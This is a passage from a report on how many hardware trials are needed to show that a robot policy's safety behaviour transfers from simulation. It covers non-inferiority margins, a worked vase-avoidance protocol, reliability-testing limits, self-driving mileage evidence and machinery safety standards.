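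Training in the simulator makes the problem worse because the policy learns to avoid violations as the simulator represents them. More simulated trials will then probably show no violations, even if the simulator omits the main cause of real accidents. A different simulator, such as a video model trained on real recordings, would not share all of these errors, but it could still omit the same hazard if the recordings rarely showed it. A Bayesian prior based on simulated results has the same weakness.

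Defenders of paired simulation can reply that the simulator's accuracy is checked against hardware trials, not assumed. This is a good answer for common outcomes. Sixty pairs were enough for SureSim to correct a simulator that scored the tomato policy too low. In the test where simulation had no predictive value, the method showed no savings in hardware trials.

The reply is much weaker for rare violations. After sixty clean pairs, the simulator could still miss violations in up to 4.9% of tasks. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 clean pairs, which is as many hardware trials as the claim would need without a simulator.

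Pairing also tests only scenes that the team can build both in hardware and in simulation. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the SureSim team took its extra simulated objects from a separate library. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 on simulated copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The method treats this gap as evidence about a wider range of real objects and lowers the hardware average of 0.825 to an estimate of about 0.78. But the gap could also come from chance or from differences between the two sets of objects, and the paired trials can't show which explanation is right because they include none of the library objects.

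Simulation avoids the circularity when developers use it to look for danger. If a simulated robot closes a laptop on a pair of scissors and the real robot then does the same, the hazard is real even if the simulator is inaccurate elsewhere. Only hardware trials can show whether a robot that behaves safely in simulation also does so in reality.

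## What evidence would support a claim that caution transferred

A developer who writes that a robot's caution carried over from simulation could mean that the robot behaved cautiously on hardware at least once, that safety training lowered its violation rate on hardware, that its violation rate on hardware is close to its rate in simulation, or that it is safe enough for people to use. Each claim needs a different comparison and a different number of trials.

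| Claim | Comparison | Hardware trials | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the cautious behaviour can happen on hardware | The same scene with and without the hazard | About 5 of each | Every attempt, and whether a person was steering |
| Reduction: safety training lowers the violation rate on hardware | A policy trained the same way but without the safety training | About 20 to 650 per policy | Counts for both policies, including failed and stopped runs |
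| Margin: the hardware rate exceeds the simulated rate by at most a stated amount | The simulated rate, with the same definitions and kinds of scene | At least 59, and preferably 234, for a 3-point margin above 2% | The margin, when the team fixed it, and the upper bound |
| Deployment: the rate is acceptable in use | A limit based on how severe and how frequent the harm would be | 299 without a violation for a limit of 1%, far more for stricter limits | The intended use, the protective equipment and later field data |

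This division into four claims is this report's own synthesis, and so are the worked trial counts. The statistical methods behind them are standard.

The reduction claim and the margin claim can each be true without the other. If the task is easy, a robot could have a 2% violation rate both in simulation and on hardware even if safety training did nothing. Conversely, suppose training cuts the rate from 20% to 2% in simulation and from 30% to 12% on hardware. The full 18-point reduction transferred, but the robot's violation rate on hardware is still six times the rate in simulation. A paper that says caution transferred should therefore support both claims or say which one it means.

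### Showing that the behaviour occurs

In principle, one run can show that a robot arm is able to stop for a person's hand. But the arm might have stopped because its software crashed, so testers also need runs without the hand.

Suppose the arm stops in all five runs with a padded dummy hand in its path and finishes the task in all five runs without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.8%, which is good evidence that the arm responds to the hand. To attribute this caution to simulation, the team also has to confirm that the policy did not learn it from real-robot examples.

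Ten runs are enough to show that the robot can stop for a hand, but not that it does so reliably, because five runs without a violation leave an upper bound of 45.1% on the violation rate.

### Showing that training made the difference

A claim that safety training reduced violations needs a comparison policy with the same demonstrations, amount of practice and speed limits, but without the safety training. If the safety-trained policy also has a lower speed limit, for example, that limit may explain its lower violation rate.

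The number of trials needed depends mostly on the comparison policy's violation rate. The following counts give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate to 2%. They come from the earlier formula for comparing two policies, with the usual correction for Fisher's test.

| Violation rate without safety training | Trials needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 40% | 19 |
| 20% | 54 |
| 10% | about 160 |
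| 5% | about 650 |

Testers can choose scenes in which an incautious robot would often fail. This makes a reduction in failures easier to detect, but the measured rates then apply only to those scenes.

The comparison also has to account for robots that are safe because they do nothing. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs on simulated household tasks with written safety rules. Before further training, the VLA π0.5 engaged with the task in 41% of runs and broke a rule in 54% of those. After training on demonstrations that followed the rules, it engaged in 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those. Multiplying the figures gives an overall violation rate of about 22% before the further training and 18% after. The overall rate hides most of the improvement because π0.5 initially avoided many violations by not attempting the task.

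This comparison still can't isolate the effect of safety training, because the trained version had also practised the tasks. A better comparison would be a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations, without screening them for safety.

### Staying within a margin of the simulated rate

Suppose a policy has a 2% violation rate in simulation and commits one violation in 20 hardware trials. If the true hardware rate were also 2%, the chance of at least one violation would be 33%, so the difference is not significant. But this doesn't show that the rates are close, because the upper bound on the hardware rate is 21.6%, more than ten times the simulated rate.

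Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than an established one. They use a non-inferiority test, in which they assume the new drug is unacceptably worse and check whether the data rule that out. They must first choose the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening they would accept.

Suppose the team knows the robot's simulated violation rate is 2% and would accept an increase of up to 3 percentage points on hardware. The claim holds only if the upper bound on the hardware rate is below 5%, so the earlier plans for a 5% limit apply: 59 trials with no violations, 93 with at most one, or 124 with at most two.

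#### Planning for adequate power

The 59-trial plan is the shortest, but it often fails policies that should pass. If the violation rate on hardware is exactly 2%, the chance of 59 trials without a violation is 0.98^59, or about 30%. A policy that transferred perfectly would fail the test about 70% of the time.

The team can make a good policy more likely to pass by running more trials and allowing more violations. For each number of allowed violations, it finds the smallest number of trials at which a policy with a 5% violation rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. It then calculates how often a good policy would pass and picks the first plan with enough power.

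| Plan | Passes if the true rate is 1% | Passes if it is 2% | Passes if it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 trials, no violations | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| 93 trials, at most 1 | 76% | 44% | 23% |
| 124 trials, at most 2 | 87% | 55% | 28% |
| 234 trials, at most 6 | 99% | 81% | 44% |
| 311 trials, at most 9 | over 99% | 90% | 54% |

A team that expects a hardware rate of 2% should plan for 234 trials to have about an 80% chance of passing the test. A hardware rate of 3% would also be within the margin, but a policy with that rate would fail the same test more often than not. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that caution was lost, and the team should publish the estimated rate and its interval along with the test result.

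The number of trials needed depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of one point instead of three, the team would need roughly 1,600 trials for the same power. With a margin of ten points, 24 trials without a violation would be enough to pass. The team should base the margin on how much harm the extra violations would do, not on how many trials it can run. Even three points is generous here, because it allows the hardware rate to be two and a half times the simulated one.

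#### When the simulated rate is uncertain

Treating the simulated rate as known is reasonable after 10,000 trials, when the 95% interval around 2% runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%, but much less so after a few hundred. *DexDICE* (2026), a method for training robots from recorded demonstrations, used 250 simulated trials per method to check policies before running 10 on the real robot. If five of 250 simulated trials contained a violation, the interval would run from about 0.7% to 4.6%. A cautious team would add the margin to the lower end, lowering the hardware limit from 5% to 3.7%.

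Ten hardware trials are also far too few for a useful margin claim. Even with no violations, they could only show that the hardware violation rate is at most about 24 points above a simulated rate of 2%. *DexDICE* used its simulated trials to avoid damaging the robot, which is a good reason to run them but doesn't require a precise comparison of rates.

The two rates must also measure the same thing. *DexDICE* detects a collision when the closest laser reading falls below 15 cm, a rule that works both in simulation and on a robot. But its safety-violation rate is the share of time steps in which the robot is too close to an obstacle. A rate of 2% could come from one long violation or from a brief one in every run, so it is not comparable with the share of trials containing a violation.

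Differences between scenes can also affect the result. Peng and colleagues applied the same written rules to a physical Franka arm in scenes that approximately matched the simulated ones, and they describe the agreement as partial. With only an approximate match, a higher rate on hardware could come from the robot's behaviour or from harder scenes.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a team has trained a robot arm in simulation to clear a table without touching a vase, and the arm touches the vase in 2% of simulated runs. The team wants to show that the training reduces contact on hardware and that the hardware contact rate stays within three percentage points of the simulated rate. It expects the comparison policy to touch the vase in about 20% of runs.

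| Hardware runs | Vase near the arm's path | Vase out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained policy | 234 | 60 |
| Comparison policy | 60 | 60 |

The runs with the vase out of reach serve the same purpose as the harmless instructions that Chen and colleagues used in *HAZARDARENA*. If the safety-trained policy clears the table much less often than the comparison policy when there is nothing to avoid, it may have become clumsy or hesitant instead of cautious. With 60 runs per policy and completion rates near 90%, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points, so this check can detect only a large loss of skill.

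Before testing, the team registers the two checkpoints, the margin, the number of runs and the definition of contact. It uses a plastic vase, so the operator has no reason to stop a run to prevent breakage. If the operator stops a run anyway, that run counts as a violation unless the controller log shows a fault that the registered plan lists as grounds for exclusion.

A program then generates a new arrangement of the table for every run, and the team estimates the simulated rate using arrangements from the same program. Reusing arrangements would lower the effective sample size. If the team ran each arrangement twice and the paired results had a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 304 hazardous runs to get as much information as 234 runs with separate arrangements would provide.

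Concentrating on the most informative arrangements could reveal weaknesses sooner. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this by choosing which combinations of camera viewpoint, table height and object position to try next within a budget of 100 real trials. However, the team would have to run those trials separately from the margin test or reweight them before including them in it.

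The policies run in random order over several days, and neither the operator nor the person scoring the videos knows which policy is running. At 2.5 minutes of labour per run, all 414 runs would take about 17 hours. Paired simulation could reduce this somewhat, but only a little when violations are rare.

A typical good result would be 5 contacts in 234 runs for the safety-trained policy and 12 in 60 for the comparison policy. Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the reduction, and the upper bound on the safety-trained policy's contact rate is about 4.4%, within the margin. The team could then say that caution transferred for this trained policy, this robot and this range of table layouts. They would have to repeat the test with newly trained copies of the policy to say the same about the training method.

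Most of the individual steps come from published work, but the combination and its numbers do not.

| Part of the protocol | Origin |
|---|---|
| Criteria written in advance, and scored by someone other than their author | Published proposal in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* |
| Policies compared blind, in mixed order, under matched conditions | Published proposal in the same paper; Arkhangelskiy also uses a blind random order |
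| Hazardous and harmless versions of a task | Published method of Chen and colleagues |
| Video and sensor data released for every run | Published practice of Arkhangelskiy |
| Stopped runs counted as violations by default | This report's synthesis |
| The non-inferiority test, its margin and the allocation of runs | This report's synthesis, using standard statistics |

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* also recommends reporting how the test's starting conditions relate to those in training. This matters for a transfer claim because a robot tested only on layouts from its training may have learned to avoid a vase in those places and nowhere else.

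### Whether the rate is low enough for deployment

A hardware rate close to the simulated one may still be too high. A 2% rate might be tolerable for touching a plastic vase, but not for striking a child. The acceptable rate depends on the severity of the harm, how often people use the robot and what would happen without it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that human performance in surgery is quite prone to failure, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the overall risk.

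#### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about systems with far stricter requirements. The most often quoted requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They cite an estimate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They asked what failure-free testing can show about such a system. If an observer starts with no particular belief about the failure rate and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the probability of surviving another t hours without one is

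t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is only 50%. Showing an even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing. A strong prior belief that the system is reliable would shorten the test, but that belief would need its own evidence.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such software would need to be tested. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that average to 114 years.

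Butler and Finelli classed any failure rate above one per 1,000 hours as low reliability. A robot that completes 59 one-minute trials without a violation has run for about an hour, and the upper bound on its violation rate is about three per hour. That is 3,000 times Butler and Finelli's threshold.

Butler and Finelli also describe a favourable case, in which a system receives an input only once a day but testers can run one in a tenth of a second. The testing time then falls from over a million years to 1.3 years, though they doubted that many real-time systems would allow this. Robot testers can do the same on a smaller scale by taking a hazard that would come up once a month in a home and presenting it many times a day. After 299 such trials without a violation, the upper bound of 1% per trial corresponds to at most about one violation in eight years from that hazard.

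Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, raising the estimated time between failures by a factor of 3.7 took nearly 12 times as much total testing. Frequent faults were found and fixed early, leaving those that rarely caused failures. Each repair could also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired version required another long run without a failure. Retraining a robot policy after a collision also risks introducing new faults.

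Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible. More tests reduce statistical uncertainty, but they leave doubts about whether the test setup is realistic and whether the software that evaluates the results is correct. For a robot trained in simulation, those doubts apply to the same simulator in which it learned to be cautious.

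#### Driving miles

Self-driving cars show how much evidence a deployment claim can require. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

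Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. One of RAND's researchers said that even 10 million would not settle whether the vehicles were safe. Ten million miles without a death would leave an upper bound of about 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. That is almost exactly RAND's target distance, which applies only if nobody dies. One fatal crash would raise the target to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Waymo's headline results also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they can't be compared directly with RAND's target.

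The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction is 55 crashes, which implies roughly 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. If the human figure is accurate, the upper bound for 3 crashes is 7.8, so the reduction is at least about 87%. Waymo could show this with 271 million miles because the difference is large and serious injuries are much more common than deaths.

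Showing a small improvement in the death rate would take much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take 5 billion miles. It also criticises that estimate and two from manufacturers for relying on the normal distribution, which is unsuitable for small counts of either crashes or robot violations.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer-reviewed. Quartz also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. In an independent study of about 50 million earlier miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). But Waymo's rate was higher than the human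 rate in Austin, one of the four cities. A system can have a low average crash rate and still do worse in one place, which is also a reason to report a robot's results for each hazard.

Most of this evidence came from carrying passengers, after Waymo had already decided the cars were safe enough to run without a driver. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher argues that the realistic question is how much confidence driving adds to what engineers already had, since nobody would develop a car without many other precautions. Similarly, the developer of a household robot needs other evidence to justify putting it in the first homes, and can then use data from those homes to justify putting it in more.

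#### Machinery safety standards

Industrial robots already have strict numerical safety targets. The international standard ISO 13849-1 covers safety functions, such as a laser scanner that detects a person and cuts power to the arm. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* that a safety function includes the whole chain from the sensor through the control logic to the switch that changes what the machine does. Its performance level describes how rarely that chain fails dangerously. The required level depends on how severe an injury could be, how long people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it.

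The levels run from a to e. Level d allows, on average, fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e fewer than one per ten million. Demonstrating level d by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years with one robot.

Engineers calculate the failure rate from data on the components, the use of duplicate channels and the share of faults that the system detects automatically. Littlewood and Strigini say that calculating a system's reliability from its parts has worked well for mechanical and electronic products. Assessors then check the design and test the equipment. Some tests of person detection check whether the scanner detects a cylinder covered in black material that reflects only 1.8% of light, similar to black corduroy trousers.

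This approach suits a protective function because the task is narrow enough for engineers to specify completely. If somebody enters the scanner's field, the arm must stop. Dangerous failures usually come from a stuck relay or a broken sensor, and manufacturers know how often such parts fail.

Component failure rates do not cover errors in a policy's judgement. A robot that pours bleach into a drinking glass may have no broken parts, because the error comes from what the policy learned. Littlewood and Strigini warn that calculations from parts also fail to account for design faults in ordinary software. It would therefore be a mistake to demand that a laboratory show fewer than one bad decision per million hours, or to treat a certified emergency stop as evidence that the policy is cautious.

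Protective functions can still make an uncertain policy usable. Suppose a policy moves towards a person once every 100 hours, and the protective stop fails one time in 10,000. If the two failures are unrelated, the arm would hit somebody about once per million hours. But they may be related. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even independently developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Dark clothing in poor light, for example, could defeat both the policy's camera and the scanner that triggers the stop.

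A protective stop also covers only the hazards it can detect, so it would not prevent the robot from pouring the bleach. The standards may not be sufficient in homes. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, they mostly assume healthy working adults who know the risks of their workplace, while a household may include children who know nothing about the robot and can't get out of its way.

### The cost to academic research

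Researchers could object that such demands would stop academic work. A student with one robot arm may have only a few weeks to test a method. Abuelsamen has proposed a testing protocol for robot hands with 57 matched trials and 100 trials on unfamiliar objects for each policy and task. Comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 runs, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. Abuelsamen acknowledges that nobody has run the protocol and that this much testing would be unprecedented for a single paper on robot hands.

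Most papers don't need to support a deployment claim, though the objection would be strong if they all had to. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that readers had misread them as setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. They also suggested that some systems could start with less stringent requirements if people openly decide to accept the risk.

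A student with 40 runs can still do useful safety research. Twenty runs for each of two policies are enough to detect a fall in the violation rate from 40% to 2%, and the paper can report that reduction with the upper bound on the remaining rate. The title and abstract should say that the method reduced violations in the tested scenes, not that it made the robot safe.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Small laboratories still couldn't make strong claims about rare harms, and careful wording may bring them less attention. Abuelsamen says reviewers would have to value 57 matched trials on one task above 20 unmatched trials on each of five tasks, and sees no sign of this.

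Five laboratories could share the work by each running 47 trials of the same policy under the same registered plan. Together they would have 235 trials, enough for the 234-trial margin test, across five rooms, five robots and five groups of operators. Results within each laboratory would probably be correlated, so the effective sample size would be below 235, but the trials would cover more of the conditions in which caution could fail than trials at one laboratory could.
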